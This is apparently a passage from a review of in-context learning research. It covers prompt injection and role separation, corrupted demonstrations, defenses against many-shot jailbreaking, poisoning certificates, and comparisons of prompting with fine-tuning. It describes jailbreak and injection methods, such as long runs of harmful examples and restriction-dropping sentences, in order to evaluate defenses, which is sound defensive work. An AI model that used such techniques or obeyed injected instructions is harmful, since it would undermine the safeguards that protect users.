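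The author's examples and everyone else's reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into forms that expected ordinary text. Developers solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no such separation. They only predict the next token, so a complete solution may never exist.

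Chat formats mark which text comes from the developer, the user and the model itself, but models don't always rely on these marks. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, then added a sentence telling it to drop its restrictions. The model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's text and 99.2% when it was in the developer's, where the model should have obeyed it. Before this training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The model had apparently learned to recognize a suspicious sentence without checking where it came from.

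Even a model that read the marks perfectly could not use them to determine who wrote a text, because they show only how the text arrived. If the company's software copies a customer's message into the developer's part of the prompt, the message is marked as the developer's.

### Accidental corruption

One wrong example can badly mislead a model when examples are its only guide to the task. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested this with two tasks in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. In one, the model must infer whether a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. In the other, made-up words stand for colors and objects. Four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights did no better than chance without examples, but scored 69 to 100% with four to eight correct ones.

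The researchers then corrupted one example. In one prompt, "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8" and "9 ? 4 = 13" show addition, but "7 ? 2 = 5" shows subtraction. The answer to "6 ? 3" should still be 9. One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight examples were correct.

Most of the new mistakes in arithmetic followed the corrupted example's rule (81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). Random mistakes would have followed that rule about half the time at most, because there were two wrong operations to choose from.

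An ideal learner that expected occasional errors would hardly be affected by one contradictory example. Suppose each example is 19 times as probable under the operation it shows as under the other. Three examples against one then favor addition by 19², or 361 to 1, and seven against one favor it by about 47 million to 1. But part of the measured loss may come from the scoring. Responses could have at most 2,048 tokens, and the scoring program took the last number in any response without a clearly marked answer. A contradictory example gives a model more to work through, so more responses may have reached the limit.

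To find out where the mistakes arise, Jiao and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. In the early and middle layers, the probes detected both the correct rule and the corrupted one. But the researchers had trained them to detect a rule even if only one example in four followed it, so this shows only that the internal state contained some information about the odd example.

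The logit lens gives better evidence that the two rules compete. Confidence in either rule appeared only in the late layers. In those layers of one model, a single corrupted example lowered the correct rule's probability from 53% to 39% and raised the wrong rule's from zero to 22%.

Some attention heads in the early and middle layers gave extra weight to certain positions in the prompt and reacted strongly to a wrong example there. Others, mostly in the late layers, supported the correct rule less once a wrong example appeared. Disabling five to ten heads of either type raised accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to 11% of its previous value, while disabling random heads lowered it slightly. For Qwen3-4B, the gain was below 2%, so these heads explain only part of the problem.

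Wrong labels did less damage in a more realistic test with familiar categories. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* studied models that return a probability for each option on a list. The study replaced some of the labels in a pool of texts with plausible wrong ones, then gave the model the most similar labeled texts from the pool as examples for each new text. With 10% of labels wrong, the main model, Jev, lost 1.8 points of accuracy, and the examples were still well worth including. With 30% wrong, it lost 7.0 points, and it was no longer clear that the examples helped. Six other models lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them did worse with the examples than without any. At 50%, Jev lost 19.3 points.

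Checking a random tenth of the pool's labels recovered only 0.7 of the 7.0 points lost, as expected from correcting a tenth of the errors. A quick spot check therefore can't repair a badly labeled pool.

### Lowering the start or slowing the growth

Long runs of harmful examples can weaken a model's trained refusals. The effect grows predictably with the number of examples, much as the Bayesian scaling laws suggest. Defenses can make the unwanted behavior less likely at the start, or make its probability rise more slowly as examples are added.

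Researchers measure this with negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model finds an answer more probable. Earlier work found that the NLL of an unwanted answer follows a power law in the number of examples, *n*:

NLL = C × n^(−α)

C is the NLL after one example, and α determines how quickly the NLL falls as examples are added. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the relationship is a straight line with an intercept set by C and a slope of −α. Suppose the unwanted answer starts to appear when the NLL falls to 1.

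| Defense | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Lower starting probability | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Slower growth | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| No growth | 10 | 0 | No number is enough |

Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by a fixed factor, four in this case, while halving α squares that number. A defense that changes only the starting probability therefore offers less protection as models accept longer prompts.

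### Training and input cleaning

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested two defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some contained a run of bad replies followed by a good one, and the training rewarded only the good one. The others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. The second was input cleaning, which strips the special markers for chat turns from the user's text. The tests of cleaning accounted for attackers who try to work around it.

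The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest run of bad examples tested (28 in one set and 48 in the others).

| Test set | No defense | Cleaning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults to the user | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

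Cleaning worked for harmful questions but not for insults. The researchers suspect it worked because this small model failed to process the altered input correctly, so it may not work on stronger models.

Training changed the slope as well as the starting level. On three of the four sets, the slope became flat or slightly positive, so more examples no longer made the bad reply more probable. On the first set of harmful questions, the slope was −0.022 with cleaning alone and −0.011 with training. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the trained model would start to fail on this set at about 256 examples. That would take roughly 32,000 tokens, four times the limit they give for this model but well within the limits of many others.

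Earlier research had found that fine-tuning changed only the intercept. Ackerman and Panickssery think their training also flattened the slope because it included examples of what an attacker's input might look like after cleaning. They tested only one small model and no more than 48 examples, so the slope may not stay flat for longer prompts.

Training had modest drawbacks. The model could still learn a new task from examples, did about as well on a standard conversation test, and refused fewer harmless requests than before. But judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations. On one set of real chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original model's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%. The researchers noticed that the trained model explained less and used fewer lists, and they expect a more varied training set to reduce the difference.

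### One safe example at the end

People who can't retrain a model can still add examples of their own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, append the same short demonstration, a harmful request and a refusal, to every prompt. The table shows attack success on a standard set called HarmBench, measured as the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer.

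| Model | No defense | One safe demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 |

Ordinary performance hardly changed. Llama's score on grade-school math fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusal rate on harmless requests in one test rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. With two defenses that require retraining, attacks on Llama succeeded 25 to 28% of the time, and those defenses harmed ordinary performance more.

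The figures warrant some caution. The paper says they all come from prompts with 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere it attributes Llama's 63.5% to 64 examples and Qwen's 39.5% to 256. The defense also reduced two other kinds of attack to exactly 0% on every model and both test sets, which is unusually uniform and deserves an independent check.

Chen and colleagues explain the attack as temporary fine-tuning, in which each harmful example moves the model's representation of the request away from the region associated with refusal. The safe example supposedly moves it back. But these models read from left to right, so text after the request can't change how the model represented the request, only what comes next.

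The position results also count against this explanation. The approximation behind it adds up the effects of the examples, so their order shouldn't matter. But attack success on Llama was 58.0% with the safe example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. A simpler explanation is that a refusal comes just before the model's answer, and the model continues in the same way. The defense would then depend on the safe example coming last. The researchers didn't test attackers who know about the fixed safe example and adapt to it.

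### Safety examples and the system prompt

Many developers also write a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a chat. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two such prompts. One assigns a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") and the other states a task (to provide "helpful, accurate, and safe responses"). The researchers added three examples to each and measured the share of safe replies under six known attacks.

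They report that examples of harmless questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, raised this share by 2.0 points on average with the role prompt and lowered it by 6.6 points with the task prompt. With examples of refusals, the changes were +2.2 and −8.7 points.

The paper's averages for the role prompt leave out a reasoning model that did worse with examples, but its averages for the task prompt include that model. The table shows averages recalculated from the paper's individual results.

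| Prompt and examples | Four models without reasoning | All five models |
|---|---|---|
| Role, harmless questions | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Role, refusals | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Task, harmless questions | −7.0 | −6.6 |
| Task, refusals | −6.9 | −8.7 |

The benefit for role prompts disappears when all five models are included. Across all four datasets, harmless examples lowered the share of safe replies by 0.6 points with the role prompt and 3.0 points with the task prompt. The evidence that harmless examples reduce safety with the task prompt is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve it with the role prompt. But the effect with the task prompt varied widely, as one model lost 21.2 points and another gained 4.7.

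Wang and colleagues propose that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. They argue that refusals do more harm because they are longer. But in the samples they print, the refusal is slightly shorter than the answer about France, and on the four models without reasoning, both kinds of example did equal harm. If extra text draws attention away from a task prompt, it should do the same to a role prompt of similar length in the same place. Wang and colleagues did not measure attention, and they tested only one wording of each prompt. The role prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests "politely but firmly", so this wording may matter more than the role. Testing several wordings of each prompt, with meaningless text of the same length as the examples as a control, would help separate these explanations.

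### What a defender can guarantee

None of these defenses guarantees that a model will ignore a stranger's examples. They lower the failure rate on the attacks researchers tried, but an attacker can try others. Warnings in the prompt offer no guarantee either. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, an automated search over 100 variants of an attack got past all three defenses that relied on wording.

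Stronger guarantees are possible for training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes certificates that bound how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter a model's prediction. One way to get such a bound is to divide the examples into groups, train a separate model on each group and combine their predictions by vote.

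The company could do something similar with its examples. Suppose it divides them permanently among nine prompts, and seven of the nine label a message "urgent". Changing two examples can change at most two votes, so "urgent" still wins by at least five to four. This holds only if the same prompt always produces the same answer. The method also takes nine runs, and the stable label it guarantees may still be wrong. Most importantly, it doesn't protect against made-up examples inside the new message, because that message appears in all nine prompts.

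The company can still limit what a wrong label does. Ordinary code can restrict who adds examples to the pool and reject any output other than "urgent" or "normal". If "urgent" only moves a message up a queue that a person reads, a customer who fools the model only gets a faster reply.

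## Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning compared on defined tasks

The company with the support inbox could also fine-tune a model on its labeled messages, then send it each new message without examples. Brown and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be more likely than prompting with examples to teach a model accidental features of a narrow set of examples. Studies that compared the two methods have reached opposite conclusions, partly because many of the comparisons were unfair.

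### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison uses the same model and the same examples for both methods. It tunes the settings of each, since fine-tuning can fail just from too few passes over the data. It also needs a score that means the same thing for both.

Early comparisons often broke the first condition. In these, GPT-3 prompted with examples did better on unfamiliar inputs than a fine-tuned model with 350 million weights. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that GPT-3 is 500 times larger, so its size could explain the result. They applied both methods with 16 examples to each of seven OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion weights.

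Their main task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. After the models had seen ordinary examples, the researchers tested them on a challenge set in which the two sentences always share their words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model that had picked up the accidental rule "shared words mean yes" would get this pair wrong. The larger fine-tuned models often did as well on the challenge set as on ordinary sentences, so fine-tuning doesn't always teach accidental rules.

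It is less clear that fine-tuning was the better method. The table shows fine-tuning's lead on the challenge set, in percentage points, with examples from each of two datasets.

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion weights | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Prompted models with up to 6.7 billion weights all scored about the same, so they had probably learned very little from their examples. At 30 billion weights, prompting began to work and fine-tuning no longer had a lead.

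Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning was better for a model with 30 billion weights. That conclusion seems to depend on how they chose among the versions of the model saved during training. The table uses the version that did best on ordinary sentences, but their main results use the one that did best on the challenge set itself. A developer would need labeled examples of the unfamiliar kind to do the same, although 50 were enough to pick a good version.

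Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, found the opposite on tasks with hidden patterns, such as answers that depended on whether something was odd or even. Models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights learned these patterns from examples in the prompt, but improved little after fine-tuning on thousands of times as many examples.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) object that this study made only one pass over the training data. In their experiments, the median best number of passes was 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because one pass over thousands of examples can update the weights more times than many passes over a few dozen.

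Ghosh and colleagues also criticize the score that Mosbach and colleagues used. A model's loss, a common measure of learning, is lower when the model gives a text more probability. Losses are hard to compare between prompting and fine-tuning, because a prompted model has different weights from a fine-tuned one and reads different text before the test item. But Mosbach and colleagues measured accuracy instead of loss. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right label more probability than the wrong one, which is close to the kind of score Ghosh and colleagues recommend.

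No study can make the two methods equal in every respect. Fine-tuning does most of its computing in advance, while a prompted model must process the examples again with each use unless the provider stores the result. The studies below match the examples given to each method but not the amount of computing.

### Facts in reverse

The largest reported advantage for prompting comes from a test of whether a model that learns a fact in one order can use it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the description before the name. GPT-3 then produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time.

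This difference is partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. But the model also failed when the training text put the name first and the answer was the name, with the right name no more probable than a random one. When the fact was in the prompt, models could reverse it easily.

The same failure can occur with instructions. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models later gave the required answer more than 80% of the time when the wording was "Answer *question* with *answer*", but less than 7% of the time when it was "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", even though the training data included 1,000 worked examples of how to apply such instructions.

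In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts with putting the texts in its prompt. In each case, they checked which of several answers the model assigned the highest probability to.

| Test | Example of what the model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities from the earlier study | A name from a description, having seen only the other order | Prompting nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
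| Comparisons with nonsense words | "glon are less dangerous than femp" from "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Prompting ahead by less |
| Syllogisms | "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Prompting well ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
| A network of facts about 110 renamed categories | Reversals and deductions | Prompting moderately ahead |
| Categories from that network with only one known fact | Everything that follows from the fact | Both weak, prompting barely ahead |

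The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the celebrity questions, while guessing among the four names offered would score 25%. A failure to reverse facts therefore doesn't fully explain the result. The model always chose names that had come after a description in training. These belonged to other celebrities, whose facts the training data gave in both orders. The model had in effect learned which names tend to end a sentence, and it applied this pattern regardless of the question.

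In the network of facts, by contrast, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have seen "eagles have wings", which gives it another way to infer "eagles are a type of bird". When a fact is isolated, the model has no related facts to use in this way.

Prompting had weaknesses too. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the prompted model much worse at the reversal test. A smaller version of Gemini did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some parts of the network, including the syllogisms. The network was the largest dataset, and the prompt held only an eighth of its documents because the model did worse with longer prompts. The two methods therefore didn't have quite equal data, though the documents repeated many of the facts.

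#### Writing out the consequences

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They had a model read the training text in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of it, then added these to the training data. With these additions, fine-tuning did nearly as well as prompting on the celebrity test and often better on the others.

The method works because it adds the missing inferences to the training data. The request for new sentences included sample reversals. The fine-tuned model could therefore learn the reversed facts directly, so its higher score doesn't show that it got better at reversing facts by itself.

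Other remedies change the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved models' performance on reversals by training them on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, scored about 80% on one reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. The failure therefore comes from training a left-to-right model on one order, and other ways of changing the weights can avoid it.

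#### A made-up procedure

One of the smaller experiments is closer to specifying a behavior by example. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions. For example, it turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and "sin" into "meep", and it has further rules for combining the results. The examples covered some combinations of rules, and the test used different ones.

Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples, such as four or eight. Adding more examples made little difference to the prompted model, whereas fine-tuning kept improving. Both methods did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. However, the score measured the output's overlap with the correct answer, so a nearly correct expression could earn most of the credit.

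### Learning a grammar

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different skill, learning the grammar of an artificial language. Their grammars generate strings by replacing symbols step by step. For example, one symbol becomes "3 1" half the time and "1 2 3" the other half, and higher-level rules determine how the pieces combine. Because the researchers define the grammar, they know which strings are valid, and no model can have seen the language in training.

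The study tested 18 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, using between 1 and 1,024 example strings and no instructions. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 passes over the examples, and the study used the best pass. Repeating the examples in the prompt only made the results worse.

The test asks whether a model can tell new valid strings from strings with a single mistake. Its score is

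AUC = probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. If one method lowers the loss on valid and invalid strings equally, its AUC stays the same, so AUC can be compared between the methods.

After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model reached an AUC above 0.99. Prompting with up to 32 strings gave average AUCs by model family from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and prompting came close in only a few, including Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

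Newer or larger models were not always better at learning from the prompt. Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat the 12-billion-parameter one. More examples did not always help either. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which accept very long prompts, stopped improving and then got worse as the prompt grew to 1,536 example strings, or about 77,000 tokens.

Results also depended on whether the same grammar was written in digits, letters or tokens that are rare in pretraining data. In Qwen2.5-7B, the choice of symbols affected prompting more than fine-tuning, and prompting did worst with the rare tokens. Renaming the symbols leaves the intended rule unchanged, so this is another irrelevant change that can make examples less effective. The result is consistent with Gemini's trouble with nonsense names.

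#### Two meanings of "unfamiliar"

Ghosh and colleagues next changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the new languages, with no further examples. Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning loses its advantage outside the training distribution.

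However, a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should reject strings that break it. The changed languages are new tasks, so low scores on them don't show that a model failed to apply the intended rule to unfamiliar inputs.

A second experiment is more relevant to that question. The researchers repeated the sentence-implication task with MNLI, which contains several genres of writing, and tested the models on genres missing from the examples. This changes the inputs but not the rule. Fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar genres. Ghosh and colleagues see the disagreement with their grammar results as a sign that natural-language datasets define "unfamiliar" poorly. But the disagreement may only show that changing the inputs is different from changing the rule.

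### Drawing a boundary

Two methods can reach the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a task simple enough to show every answer on a map. Each input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 99 that marks a point on a grid. Points on one side of a straight line are labeled "Baz" and points on the other side are labeled "Rud".

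The main model was Llama3-8B. In-context prompting and fine-tuning used the same examples, up to 200 for each label, and the tests covered all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy rose at about the same rate with both methods and reached a similar level, though the fine-tuned model was more confident.

The maps showed two habits in the prompted model, especially when it had few examples:

- It favored boundaries near the diagonal, as if the question were "Which number is larger?" When the true line was at 30 degrees, the model's line was too steep, and when it was at 60 degrees, the model's line was too shallow.
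- It relied too much on numbers it had already seen. If the pair (20, 70) had the label "Baz", the model tended to give that label to other pairs that contained 20 or 70 in the same position.

Both habits make some lines easier than others. Across 20 sets of examples for each angle, the prompted model did best when the line was horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The fine-tuned model also did better at these angles, but the diagonal influenced it less. Qwen and Gemma models showed the same habits. An overall accuracy score would not show these patterns, because the mistakes are concentrated near particular parts of the boundary.

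#### When the labels alternate

The order of the examples caused the most striking failure. When the two labels strictly alternated and the last example had the second label, the prompted model gave the first label to every pair it was asked to label, including pairs that appeared in the prompt with the second label. This happened with all ten sets of examples.

The examples fit the rules "label by position on the grid" and "switch labels each time" equally well, an ambiguity their author could easily miss. Longer repeating patterns, such as one that repeats every eight examples, had little or no effect on accuracy.

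Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping examples by label can lower accuracy. This experiment suggests that a random order is better than either grouping or strict alternation. The researchers tested alternation only with prompting. It should cause less trouble in fine-tuning if each example is a separate training text, because the model then never sees one label while predicting the next.

#### Inside the model

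Confavreux and colleagues also compared how the models represented the inputs internally. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the representations of the 10,000 inputs had collapsed into two opposite clusters, one for each label, while those in the prompted model remained more varied. This collapse may explain why the fine-tuned model was more confident, and the researchers suspect that the lost detail could make it harder to transfer what the model learned to another task. They did not test either idea by changing the representations, so the evidence is only correlational.

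### Where the gain comes from

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to put both methods on the same scale. They measure how much a set of examples helps by comparing the probability of the correct output with and without them:

gain = log₂(probability with the examples / probability without them)

The unit is the bit, and one bit means that the probability doubled. Both prompting and fine-tuning turn the examples into some kind of memory, Z. In a prompted model, this is the internal state computed from the prompt, and in a fine-tuned model it is the new weights. For either one, the average gain on a new output Q is

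E[gain] = I(Q; Z) + KL(P‖p₀) − E[KL(P_Z‖p_Z)]

KL measures how many bits a prediction loses, on average, by using the second set of probabilities when the first is correct. The three terms are:

- **Information stored**, I(Q; Z): how much the memory reveals about the new output.
- **Prior correction**, KL(P‖p₀): how far the model's predictions without examples, p₀, are from P, the correct probabilities before anyone has seen the examples.
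- **Decoding loss**, the last term: how far the model's actual predictions, p_Z, fall short of P_Z, the best predictions that anyone could make from the same memory.

Suppose half of all companies mark complaints "A" and other messages "B", while the other half do the reverse. Without examples, each letter has a 50% chance of being right for a new message. But a model prompted without examples might assign each letter a probability of only 10%, with the remaining 80% going to words such as "Sorry".

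Raising the probability of each letter from 10% to 50% gains log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Examples with randomly chosen letters can provide this prior correction, because they show that the answer should be A or B. Correct examples also show which letter this company uses for complaints, which adds one more bit. If the model then gives the right letter a probability of 90% instead of 100%, the decoding loss is 0.15 bits and the total gain is 3.17 bits. Nearly three-quarters of that gain didn't require correct labels.

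This explains why random labels still help and how they can also do harm. A model that treated the random letters as evidence might give 90% probability to a letter that had only an even chance of being right. The decoding loss would then be 0.74 bits, leaving an average gain of 1.58 bits.

The equation also fits the distinction between recognizing a task and learning one. If every company labeled complaints the same way, the examples would add no information about how to label a new complaint. All the improvement would come from correcting the prior, which corresponds to task recognition. The stored information matters when the mapping could have been different.

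The equation holds for any model, so it can't predict how large each term will be. Chlon and Huang write that it shows why random labels help, but it only sets a limit on how much they can help, and a particular model may gain much less.

#### Comparing the two memories

Chlon and Huang trained a small transformer to learn linear functions from examples, then compared prompting with fine-tuning. When all the examples fit in the prompt, prompting outperformed fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. When they didn't fit, the prompted model could use only the last 8 or 16, so its gain stopped growing. The gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 bits with 1,024, close to the limit of 11.5. Fine-tuning overtook prompting at 128 examples when the prompt held 8, and at 256 when it held 16.

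If all the examples fit in the prompt, a transformer's memory retains everything in them, so any remaining advantage of fine-tuning must come from the prompted model's decoding loss. In a test with Shakespeare passages that fit in GPT-2's prompt, fine-tuning was better than prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. GPT-2 therefore failed to use some of the useful information in its prompt. It is an old and weak model, and newer ones may lose less.

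The reversal test can be described in the same terms. A fine-tuned model that names the composer 96.7% of the time has clearly stored the fact, so its failure in the other direction looks like decoding loss. Chlon and Huang suggest that this happens because training on a fact changes the weights at a right angle to the change that would help with the reversed fact. The first step of training therefore gives no benefit in reverse. This argument covers only the start of training, so it doesn't explain why the benefit fails to appear later.

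### Which failures belong to which method

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different tasks. In the reversal test, a single sentence contains the answer and the model has to use it in a new way. This favors prompting, since the model can refer to the sentence while it answers. To learn a grammar, a model has to combine small clues from hundreds of strings, which fine-tuning does well by repeatedly updating the weights. Dividing a grid with a line is easy enough for both methods, so they differ in the kinds of mistakes they make.

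Prompting with examples and fine-tuning share some failures. Mosbach and colleagues found that, with either method, results varied widely between sets of examples, even when the model and the number of examples stayed the same. Models also keep habits from pretraining under both methods, as the easier angles on the grid show. Neither method worked well for drawing conclusions about a category when the training text gave only one fact about it.

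Other failures mainly affect one method:

| Cause of failure | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alternate | Can replace the intended rule | Not tested, probably little effect |
| Unfamiliar symbols or names | Often much worse | Smaller effect in the grammar tests |
| More examples than the model can use | Stops improving or gets worse | Can continue to improve |
| Facts given in only one order | Little difficulty | Often fails in the other order |
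| Too few passes over the data | Does not apply | Can leave the task unlearned |

Most of the evidence for this table comes from models with 30 billion weights or fewer and from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. Current models may make better use of long prompts and unfamiliar symbols. Neither Berglund and colleagues nor Lampinen and colleagues ran the reversal test on reasoning models, which can write out a reversed fact before they answer.

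The company's choice depends on what it wants the model to learn. A rule that staff state once, such as a list of which customers get priority, is safer in the prompt, where the model can apply it whatever order the facts come in. Fine-tuning is better suited to a boundary that only becomes clear from thousands of labeled messages. If the company isn't sure, it can test both methods on the same new messages, including some that use the same facts in a different order.

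## Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning compared on general conduct

Suppose the company now wants a model to answer customers as well as sort their messages. A reply can be almost anything, unlike sorting, which has two permitted outputs. The reply should, for instance, be honest about delivery dates and not reveal one customer's details to another. No set of examples can cover every request, so the examples have to convey a general way of behaving that the model applies to requests unlike any of them.

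### Three examples for a base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by examining how assistant training changes a base model. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model had chosen. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or parts of refusals.

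Lin and colleagues saw this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and later training mostly teaches it a style. But a few tokens can decide an answer, since a reply that starts with "Sorry" usually ends as a refusal. The base model also had the chat model's answer up to each point as context, which made agreement easier.

If the change is mostly in style, a few examples might be enough to produce it. The researchers' method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful and harmless assistant and three fixed examples before every request, totaling 1,011 tokens. The example questions are about renewable energy, getting a suspect to confess without violating their rights, and torturing a friend who stole money. The answers have a friendly opening, detailed points and a closing summary. The answer about torture explains the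 ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

GPT-4 scored replies to 800 ordinary requests on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT scored replies to 200 harmful requests on safety. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
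| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style and content of the examples mattered. With plain examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7b scored 3.18 overall and 1.97 for safety, compared with a safety score of 4.29 with URIAL. Lin and colleagues cautioned that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require fine-tuning.

### A harder test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, an established set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores the model's replies from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the paper's nine pairs of models.

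| Model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first turn in only two of the nine pairs, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. It lost on the second turn in all nine. Some of its apparent success came from a setting that makes the model always choose its most probable token. With that setting, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

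Pairing questions with the right answers matters far more here than in the classification tests by Min and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first turn with six correct examples and 6.25 without examples. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer to the next question, the score fell to 2.13, probably because the examples demonstrated replying to something the user hadn't asked. With the answers alone, the model still scored 6.98.

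First-turn scores stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the base models on examples from the same source. On the first turn, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score.

Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn. Its scores rose as the researchers added examples, while the prompted models scored below the base model with no prompt. None of the examples used for either method included a follow-up question. Adding three two-turn examples to URIAL raised Llama's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.43. Much of the prompted models' failure therefore came from the lack of follow-up questions in their examples, although the fine-tuned models improved without them.

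Later work has improved the prompts without closing the gap in general. *RIDE* (2025) reports that restyled examples let the base Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat its official instruction-tuned version on three datasets. But this was one of the two pairs of base and tuned models in which the base model with URIAL had already won on the first turn. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) found that a model doesn't always need the examples throughout its response, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the base and chat models differ most in the first few tokens.

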